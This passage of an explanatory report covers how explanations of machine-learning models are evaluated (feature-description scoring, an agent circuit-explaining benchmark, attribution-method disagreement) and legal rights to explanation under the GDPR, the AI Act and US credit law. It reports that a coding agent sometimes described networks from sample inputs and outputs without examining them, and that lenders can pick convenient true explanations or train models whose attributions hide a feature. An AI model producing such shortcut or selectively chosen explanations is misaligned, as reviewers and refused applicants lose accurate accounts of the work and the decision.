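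Descriptions carry information even without the shortcut. On the randomly cut texts, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the features. An open Llama model scored 0.194 and 0.019. Jev also ranked the features in much the same order on both kinds of text (a rank correlation of 0.73), so the shortcut may raise scores without changing the ranking much. With only 49 features, Chen couldn't rule out some reordering.

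OpenAI's data from 2023 has a similar weakness. Because a neuron is inactive in most random texts, Bills and colleagues scored descriptions on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activated the neuron most. Over 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity throughout the five most activating texts, and none anywhere else, had an average correlation of 0.227 with actual activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 wasn't told which texts were which, so it couldn't have used this rule, but a simulator can evidently get a fair score by recognising which texts activate the neuron without identifying which words in them do.

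Chen recommends publishing every score beside the best score a rule can get without the description. This comparison takes almost no effort and would have revealed the problem immediately.

### Scoring the same feature twice

A feature's score should also stay roughly the same when somebody repeats the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the descriptions, and their exact wording. They measured stability with the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC:

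ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one draw. If a second draw gives the same three scores, the ICC is 1. If it gives 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, the average is still 0.6, but the estimated ICC falls below zero. Van der Ben and colleagues count anything under 0.5 as poor. These are their results for learned features of Apertus-8B, an open language model:

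| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Model writing the descriptions | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The second row is the most damaging because there is no reason to prefer one random draw over another. With simulation and detection scoring, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on the next about as much as two random sets of ten would.

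Some of the instability in the first row may be real, since a feature that responds to computer code will look different on Wikipedia. But scores also changed a lot between two collections of general web text. An ICC can also be low because the features are all about equally easy to describe, which leaves little real difference to measure.

Many papers use these scores to argue that one autoencoder design is better than another. In this study, the design accounted for at most 11% of the variation in scores, while the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores for a smaller model, Pythia-160M. A researcher who compares two designs on a single draw could easily mistake chance for a difference between the designs.

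Fuzzing agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' test, but in this test even rewording the description changed its scores. The two findings are compatible, since agreement on one run doesn't show that a second run would produce the same scores. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several draws before interpreting any difference. They used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, so they didn't measure how much changing the scorer would add to the variation.

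Zhang and Wang found that the features responsible for most of the activation had slightly worse descriptions than the rest. Judges put three texts in the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the others. An average that weights every feature equally will also hide this small gap.

### People who see more than the strongest examples

Human ratings of neuron descriptions have also been flawed, because raters usually see only the inputs that activate a neuron most. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier responds to dogs, and its description is "animals". The top pictures all show animals, so raters approve the description, even though pictures of cats and horses don't activate the neuron.

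Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked people which photographs contained the thing described, and correlated their answers with the neuron's activations across a collection of photographs. Labelling the full collection would have cost about $600 for one description. Two shortcuts reduced this to 72 cents. SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, estimated which photographs mattered most to the correlation, and people labelled 90 of those, with weights to correct for the selection.

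The other shortcut handles mistakes, which raters made about 13% of the time. Suppose 1% of photographs contain a lizard and two raters both say that this one does. The probability that they are right is

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

so the lizard is probably not there. If SigLIP had already put the chance at 50%, the same two votes would raise it to 98%.

The study evaluated descriptions from five methods for 200 neurons in two image classifiers and cost $720. The best method had an average correlation of only 0.19. Two newer methods that use language models scored 0.12, possibly because they focus on the strongest activations and produce descriptions that are too specific.

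Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that SigLIP could have done the scoring, since it ranked the methods much as people did. But SigLIP also played a large part in the human study, and the winning method used it to help produce its descriptions. Their results with SigLIP's estimates left out of the vote-counting are a fairer check. For one classifier, the order was identical to SigLIP's. For the other, the same method came first, but one that SigLIP had ranked fourth came second.

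### Agents that explain circuits

A *circuit* is a group of components that carry out a task together. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 small networks with 163 components in total. Each network learned to imitate a short program, so the job of each component is known. For example, one network computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its first component detects each x, and its second averages the results.

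The agent HyVE observes a component, proposes what it does, and designs an experiment to check. To test whether the first component detects x, HyVE swapped that component's output on an x with its output on another letter, and the network's answers changed almost exactly as predicted. HyVE identified 83% of the tasks when Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reasoning and 63% when GPT-5.4 did.

Two language models judged the agent's descriptions against the known answers, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower mark. Two people did the same for a sample. To compare them, they used Cohen's *kappa*, which removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

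κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each pass 80% of descriptions, they would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Kappa is about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. For marks on a three-point scale, Khan and colleagues used a version that counts marks one point apart as half a disagreement.

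| What they judged | Two people | People and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a component's role | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Description of the whole task | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Soundness of the planned experiment | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Khan and colleagues left the third score out of the benchmark's official measures because it was too unreliable. The language models were not the only cause, since they agreed with people about as well as the two people agreed with each other. One plan was to disable the averaging component and see whether the answers got worse. Worse answers would show that the component matters, but not that it computes an average, so judges can reasonably differ over how much credit the plan deserves.

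For the first two rows, the judge was given the right answer and only had to decide whether the description meant the same thing. Most real networks have no such answer, so the main evidence for a description is the experiment, which the judges had difficulty assessing.

An agent can produce a good description of a network without examining it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31, and in four it worked out the task from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the network.

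They also tried HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B that take part in adding three numbers, and people judged the descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had led the benchmark on descriptions, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but they are enough reason for caution about applying benchmark scores to a real model.

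### Activations, causes and understanding

Simulation, detection and fuzzing measure whether a description predicts when a neuron or feature is active, provided a shuffled description does much worse on the same texts. They don't establish how the feature affects the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons for both activation and effect. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates in predicting activation, and little or no success in describing what the neurons caused.

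Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. For such cases, they strengthen the feature while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability that another language model assigns to the description. Features that scored well on this causal test tended to score slightly worse on fuzzing. The causal score is therefore more relevant for a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour by adjusting a feature, and the detection score for one who wants to flag certain kinds of text.

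Neither score tests human understanding. Oikarinen and colleagues' study comes closest, because people used each description to pick out pictures, and the score depended on whether their choices matched the neuron's activity. Another problem, according to Atkinson and Feucht, is that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague. One proposal is to write descriptions in a programming language, which would be precise but suit even fewer readers.

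### When nobody reads the description

Most of these descriptions will never be read by a person. If a researcher averages a million scores to compare two autoencoders, people will read only the average. If a program uses the descriptions to choose which features to adjust, they need to be right about activations or effects, but they hardly need to be in English because no person has to understand them.

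OpenAI hopes eventually to use methods like these to look for problems in its largest models before and after release. The people deciding on a release would still rely on descriptions they had never seen. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible for people to review, which would at least show them where the evidence is limited.

In other cases a person reads a handful of descriptions out of millions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's language model takes account of where applicants live. She searches the descriptions for "neighbourhood" and finds five features. She can test those five by strengthening or removing each one and seeing whether the model's recommendations change. But her search will miss a feature that tracks neighbourhoods if it is described as "street furniture", however high the descriptions' average score is. To find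 it, she would have to change the postcode in some applications and see which features respond, whatever their descriptions.

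## Who decides when the explainer can choose the explanation?

An auditor with access to a bank's model can choose her own tests, but a refused applicant has only the bank's letter. The bank chooses what goes into that letter, which attribution method to run, and which baseline to use. These choices matter because different methods often give different answers, and the bank may have reasons to prefer one of them.

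### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They counted it as disagreement when methods picked different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. Differences in the scores alone didn't count, since 24 of the 25 thought scores from different methods weren't comparable. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and another in which it counted against refusing the same loan.

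Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest looks at the k features with the largest scores, ignoring signs:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

*Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, *sign agreement* only if it has the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* only if both match. The other two measures, rank correlation and *pairwise rank agreement*, compare how the two methods order any set of features the user cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

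Suppose two methods explain one refusal at a bank that uses four features:

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −6 | −5 |
| Debts | −4 | −2 |
| Years in the job | +3 | −4 |
| Age | +1 | +1 |

For the top three features, feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is 0.67, and both rank agreement and signed rank agreement are 0.33. Over all four features, the rank correlation is 0.8 and pairwise rank agreement is 0.83. The methods agree perfectly or rather badly, depending on the measure. The applicant would probably care most that they disagree on whether her years in the job helped or hurt her.

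Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which has seven facts and a reoffending risk score for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of German credit records with 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where every word is a feature. For most pairs of methods on the news articles, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same position in both lists.

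The highest and lowest rank correlations between methods both came from photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches of each picture, had a correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

On the defendants' records, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either in the second. This is to be expected from their definitions, because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only when the methods share choices such as the baseline and how to treat absent features. Otherwise the methods compute different quantities, and agreement would be surprising.

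A good part of the disagreement therefore comes from asking different questions, and both answers can be correct. This doesn't help an applicant who reads in her letter that income was the "most important factor", because she can't tell from that phrase which question the bank asked.

### How data scientists choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people (13 academic researchers and 12 who worked in industry) pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. The participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed 68% of the time. When they saw any disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on, if either.

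They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, rather than the explanation on the screen. In another third, they said one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23%, they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who picks the explanation that looks more sensible could discard the one that shows a model relying on race.

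Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, such as using whichever method was easiest to implement or had the best documentation. Five had no way of settling them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The group was small and the study dates from 2022, but most of these participants had no principled way to choose an explanation, even though they had no obvious reason to prefer a particular answer.

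### Newer measurements

Even a change in how a bank records age can alter the attribution scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed, replaced exact ages with age bands and recomputed the attributions. Depending on the set-up, 45% to 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP scores but kept the same predicted class. The score for age changed by more than its normal variation between runs in all six set-ups with KernelSHAP, but in only two with LIME.

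LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's even when nothing had changed, which made real changes harder to detect. The paper also proves that putting ages into bands is equivalent to explaining the same model for a slightly different person against a slightly different baseline, so the new SHAP scores weren't mistakes.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods mainly to how they divide the joint effects of features and how they treat correlated features. It proposes splitting the possible inputs into regions where neither matters much. Suppose a model counts income for homeowners and ignores it for renters. Income and home ownership interact across all applicants, but among homeowners alone the model depends only on income, so the methods give the same explanation. The applicant would then get a clear account of how the bank treats people in her region, but not of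 how being in that region affected her result.

Agreement between explanation methods can be useful evidence. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement as a sign that a result isn't an artefact of one technique, and disagreement as a reason to investigate before acting. But methods can also agree because they share a flaw. At the two-feature bank, for example, occlusion and gradient times input agreed because both double-counted.

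*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to also control how much explanation methods disagree about a model, by adjusting its training. This could be helpful inside a company, but an outsider learns less from seeing the methods agree, since the developer trained the model to produce that agreement.

### When the explainer has something to gain

A company that is debugging its own model, or building a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it, wants the most informative explanation it can get. A bank that has refused a loan is in a different position, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. Their argument concerns explanations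 computed after a decision by a model too complicated to read, and it runs roughly like this:

1. People want an explanation so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation is no use for any of these.
2. A complicated model has no single true explanation, only many defensible ones.
3. The company picks among them, and its interest is to pick one that nobody can contest.
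4. An outsider can check the company's choice only by running the model, and anyone who can run the model can look for unfair treatment directly.

So the explanation is harmful if nobody checks it and redundant if somebody can.

The second and third steps apply even to the two-feature bank. To explain why the applicant scored 8, the bank can compare her with somebody who got the loan. It has many such people to choose from, and Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the same scores for each of these three:

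| Successful applicant used as the baseline | That person's score | Income | Years | Main reason for the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 3, 3 years in the job | 12 | −4 | 0 | Low income |
| Income 2, 5 years in the job | 12 | 0 | −4 | Too little time in the job |
| Income 3, 4 years in the job | 15 | −4.5 | −2.5 | Mostly low income |

Suppose the bank worries that its treatment of income shuts out part-time workers, and that somebody might complain. It can use the second row and never mention income, and every number in the letter will still be correct.

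Real models give a company more ways to influence its explanations. Bordt and colleagues show that it can do so through its choice of explanation method, the method's settings, the baseline data and the model itself. Using one common type of model on the German credit records, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. On a set of diabetes records, a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) isolates the effect of model type by using SHAP throughout and comparing different types of model whose predictions match.

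Readers may not be able to tell from the scores that something is wrong. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier to 96% accuracy on breast-cancer data and another of the same kind on that data with random labels. It was hard to tell from the SHAP explanations which was which. According to Bordt and colleagues, developers can also deliberately build a model whose attributions hide a feature it uses.

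Trust doesn't keep the bank honest, because a refused applicant may deal with it only once. People come to trust an expert by testing the expert's explanations over the years, and the expert has a reputation to lose.

### How far the argument goes

The second step is too strong as it stands. Once the method, baseline and model are fixed, the scores are either right or wrong, and anyone with access can recompute them. The bank's freedom is in choosing those three. A regulator could limit that freedom by requiring every lender to use the same baseline, or by letting the applicant choose whom she is compared with. The bank would still choose the model, and an examiner would find it hard to argue that a random forest was an improper choice when it predicts as well as the alternative.

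Bordt and colleagues suggest that a society unwilling to leave companies this discretion should forbid such models in favour of ones people can read. That would help with checking, but companies could still choose which explanation to give. For example, the two-feature bank could still write three different letters, even though its formula fits on one line.

The fourth step is right about examiners. Bordt and colleagues advise them to ignore the company's explanations and test the model on data of their own choosing, much as an auditor would vary an applicant's postcode. But an examiner can't review every refusal, and the applicant can't run the model at all. A specific explanation is useful to her in another way, because it commits the bank to a claim that can be checked. If the bank writes that an income of $25,000 would have been enough, one run of the model will show whether that is true,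 and a false statement could be used against the bank later. Statements about what would have changed the decision serve this purpose better than a sentence such as "income was an important factor", which is compatible with almost anything.

It doesn't stop the bank from choosing the true statement that suits it best. To limit that choice, the applicant needs rules about what an explanation must contain and someone with the power to examine the decision behind it.

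### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 allows them only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has consented. In those two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

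A lender can't necessarily avoid these rules by buying its scores from another company. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, lawyers still disagreed about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation. The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting"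 and claimed that trade secrets protected the rest.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give her. The list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

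That court then asked the CJEU what the law requires. The CJEU answered that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, and the system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The Austrian court could, however, accept an explanation of the extent to which different data about her would have changed the result.

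The judges had some trouble interpreting the word "meaningful" because its sense varies between the regulation's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information and the Romanian to relevant information, while the German and English words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other.

The resulting standard has three requirements. The explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the company really did. The person has to be able to understand it. It also has to let her contest the decision, because the judges see that as the main purpose of the right. An explanation can meet one requirement and fail another. The formula of a large network, for example, would be faithful but not intelligible.

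A bare list of attribution scores would probably fail too because, as the three single-feature banks showed, it doesn't reveal how different data would have changed the result. Scores could still help a bank find which of her data mattered, if it avoided conditional Shapley values, which can credit data the model never uses. Telling her she needed $25,000 of income or four years in the job comes much closer to what the judges described.

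Under the same judgment, a company that says it can't explain itself without revealing secrets must show the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The judges held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

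This gives the applicant something like the examiner Bordt and colleagues had in mind. Article 58 lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work, so they don't have to rely on the company's letter. But the procedure can be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

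### A second right, with an awkward date

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. According to the copy of *Article 86* on the legal website RGPD, the right applies to people seriously affected by a decision that a company or public body bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision.

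This right can apply even when the decision isn't wholly automated. If a loan officer reads the model's score and then decides for himself, the applicant may have no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, but Article 86 of the AI Act could still apply. The bank has the duty to explain, even if it bought the software elsewhere. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, has published an argument that the new right may have little practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR's right.

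It isn't clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems, because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 86 is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*), and the new regulation didn't change its date, so formally it has applied since August 2026.

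But the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections and applies only from 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in an annex, and that the list already exists. The bank's reading seems more natural, since Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed, but a court could disagree.

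The Act generally covers a high-risk system that was in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps using such a model without significant changes may therefore owe nobody an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires something narrower. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and doesn't let it say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. So the two-feature bank can't just tell its applicant that she scored 8 and needed 10. It could comply by naming her income and her time in the job, without saying how much of either would have been enough. A true reason may not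 give her any way to get the loan, as with the family who cleared the asset limit but still owned a home.

The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose how to select reasons from a scoring system. They can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. They can also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

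These are two different baselines, and they can give different answers. Suppose a lender adds up points for income and for time in the job, and the pass mark is 43:

| | Income | Time in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 10 |
| Average of people who only just passed | 25 | 18 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 16 |

Compared with people who only just passed, she lost 5 points on income and 8 on time in the job. Compared with everyone, she lost 10 on income and 6 on time in the job. Her main reason is time in the job under the first comparison and income under the second. This hardly matters with two factors, because the lender can give both as reasons. With 50 factors and room for about four reasons, the choice of baseline could keep a factor out of the letter.

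Attribution fits this system better than it fits the European one. A lender can compute Shapley values against a baseline of applicants who only just passed, use them to pick the reasons, and then write those reasons in words. The scores themselves would not count as specific reasons, and the lender would have to be right that the scores identify the principal reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, used to give more guidance on this. Its Circular 2022-03 covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a summary of the bureau's position, lenders remained responsible for the notices even if another company had supplied the model. The bureau also warned in the circular that explanations computed afterwards only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them.

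The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025). PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* also lists it among the withdrawn documents. Morgan Lewis counted at least 33 guidance documents that the bureau had not withdrawn. A lender who wants to rely on another circular, such as the 2023 one on using the bureau's sample forms for these notices, should check its current status first.

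Lenders must still give specific reasons, because withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the Act or Regulation B. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), from another law firm, Venable, adds that courts, plaintiffs and state regulators may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents. A lender that stopped checking its explanations in May 2025 could still lose a lawsuit over them.

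### Who sets, applies and reviews the standard

The three regimes divide up the work of setting the standard, applying it and reviewing the result in similar ways:

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | EU legislators, as interpreted by the CJEU | EU legislators | Congress and the CFPB |
| Who applies it first | The company responsible for the data | The company or public body using the AI system | The lender |
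| Who reviews the result | Data protection authorities and courts | Market surveillance authorities and courts | Federal regulators and courts |
| Would attribution scores alone be enough? | Probably not | Probably not | No, but they can help select the reasons |

In all three regimes, the party with an interest in the answer writes the first version. Review usually begins only if somebody complains, and an applicant who receives a plausible letter may see no reason to complain. The choice among true explanations matters most here, because a reviewer can catch a false reason by running the model, but none of the three regimes clearly forbids a bank from choosing the more convenient of two true ones. The American rule comes closest, because a lender may not leave out a principal reason, although the lender's method helps determine which reasons are principal.

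None of these rules provides for a program or a language model to assess the quality of an explanation, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* doesn't discuss the possibility. When the court in Vienna needed to know whether CK had received enough information, it appointed a human expert. A regulator might still accept automated assessments in its everyday work, since the written rules don't settle that.

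Nothing in these rules prevents a bank from using a language-model judge to improve its drafts, but a high rating has no special legal weight. If the applicant complains that her letter was misleading, the authority can ask what the model did with her data, and the bank will have to answer regardless of how the judge rated the letter.
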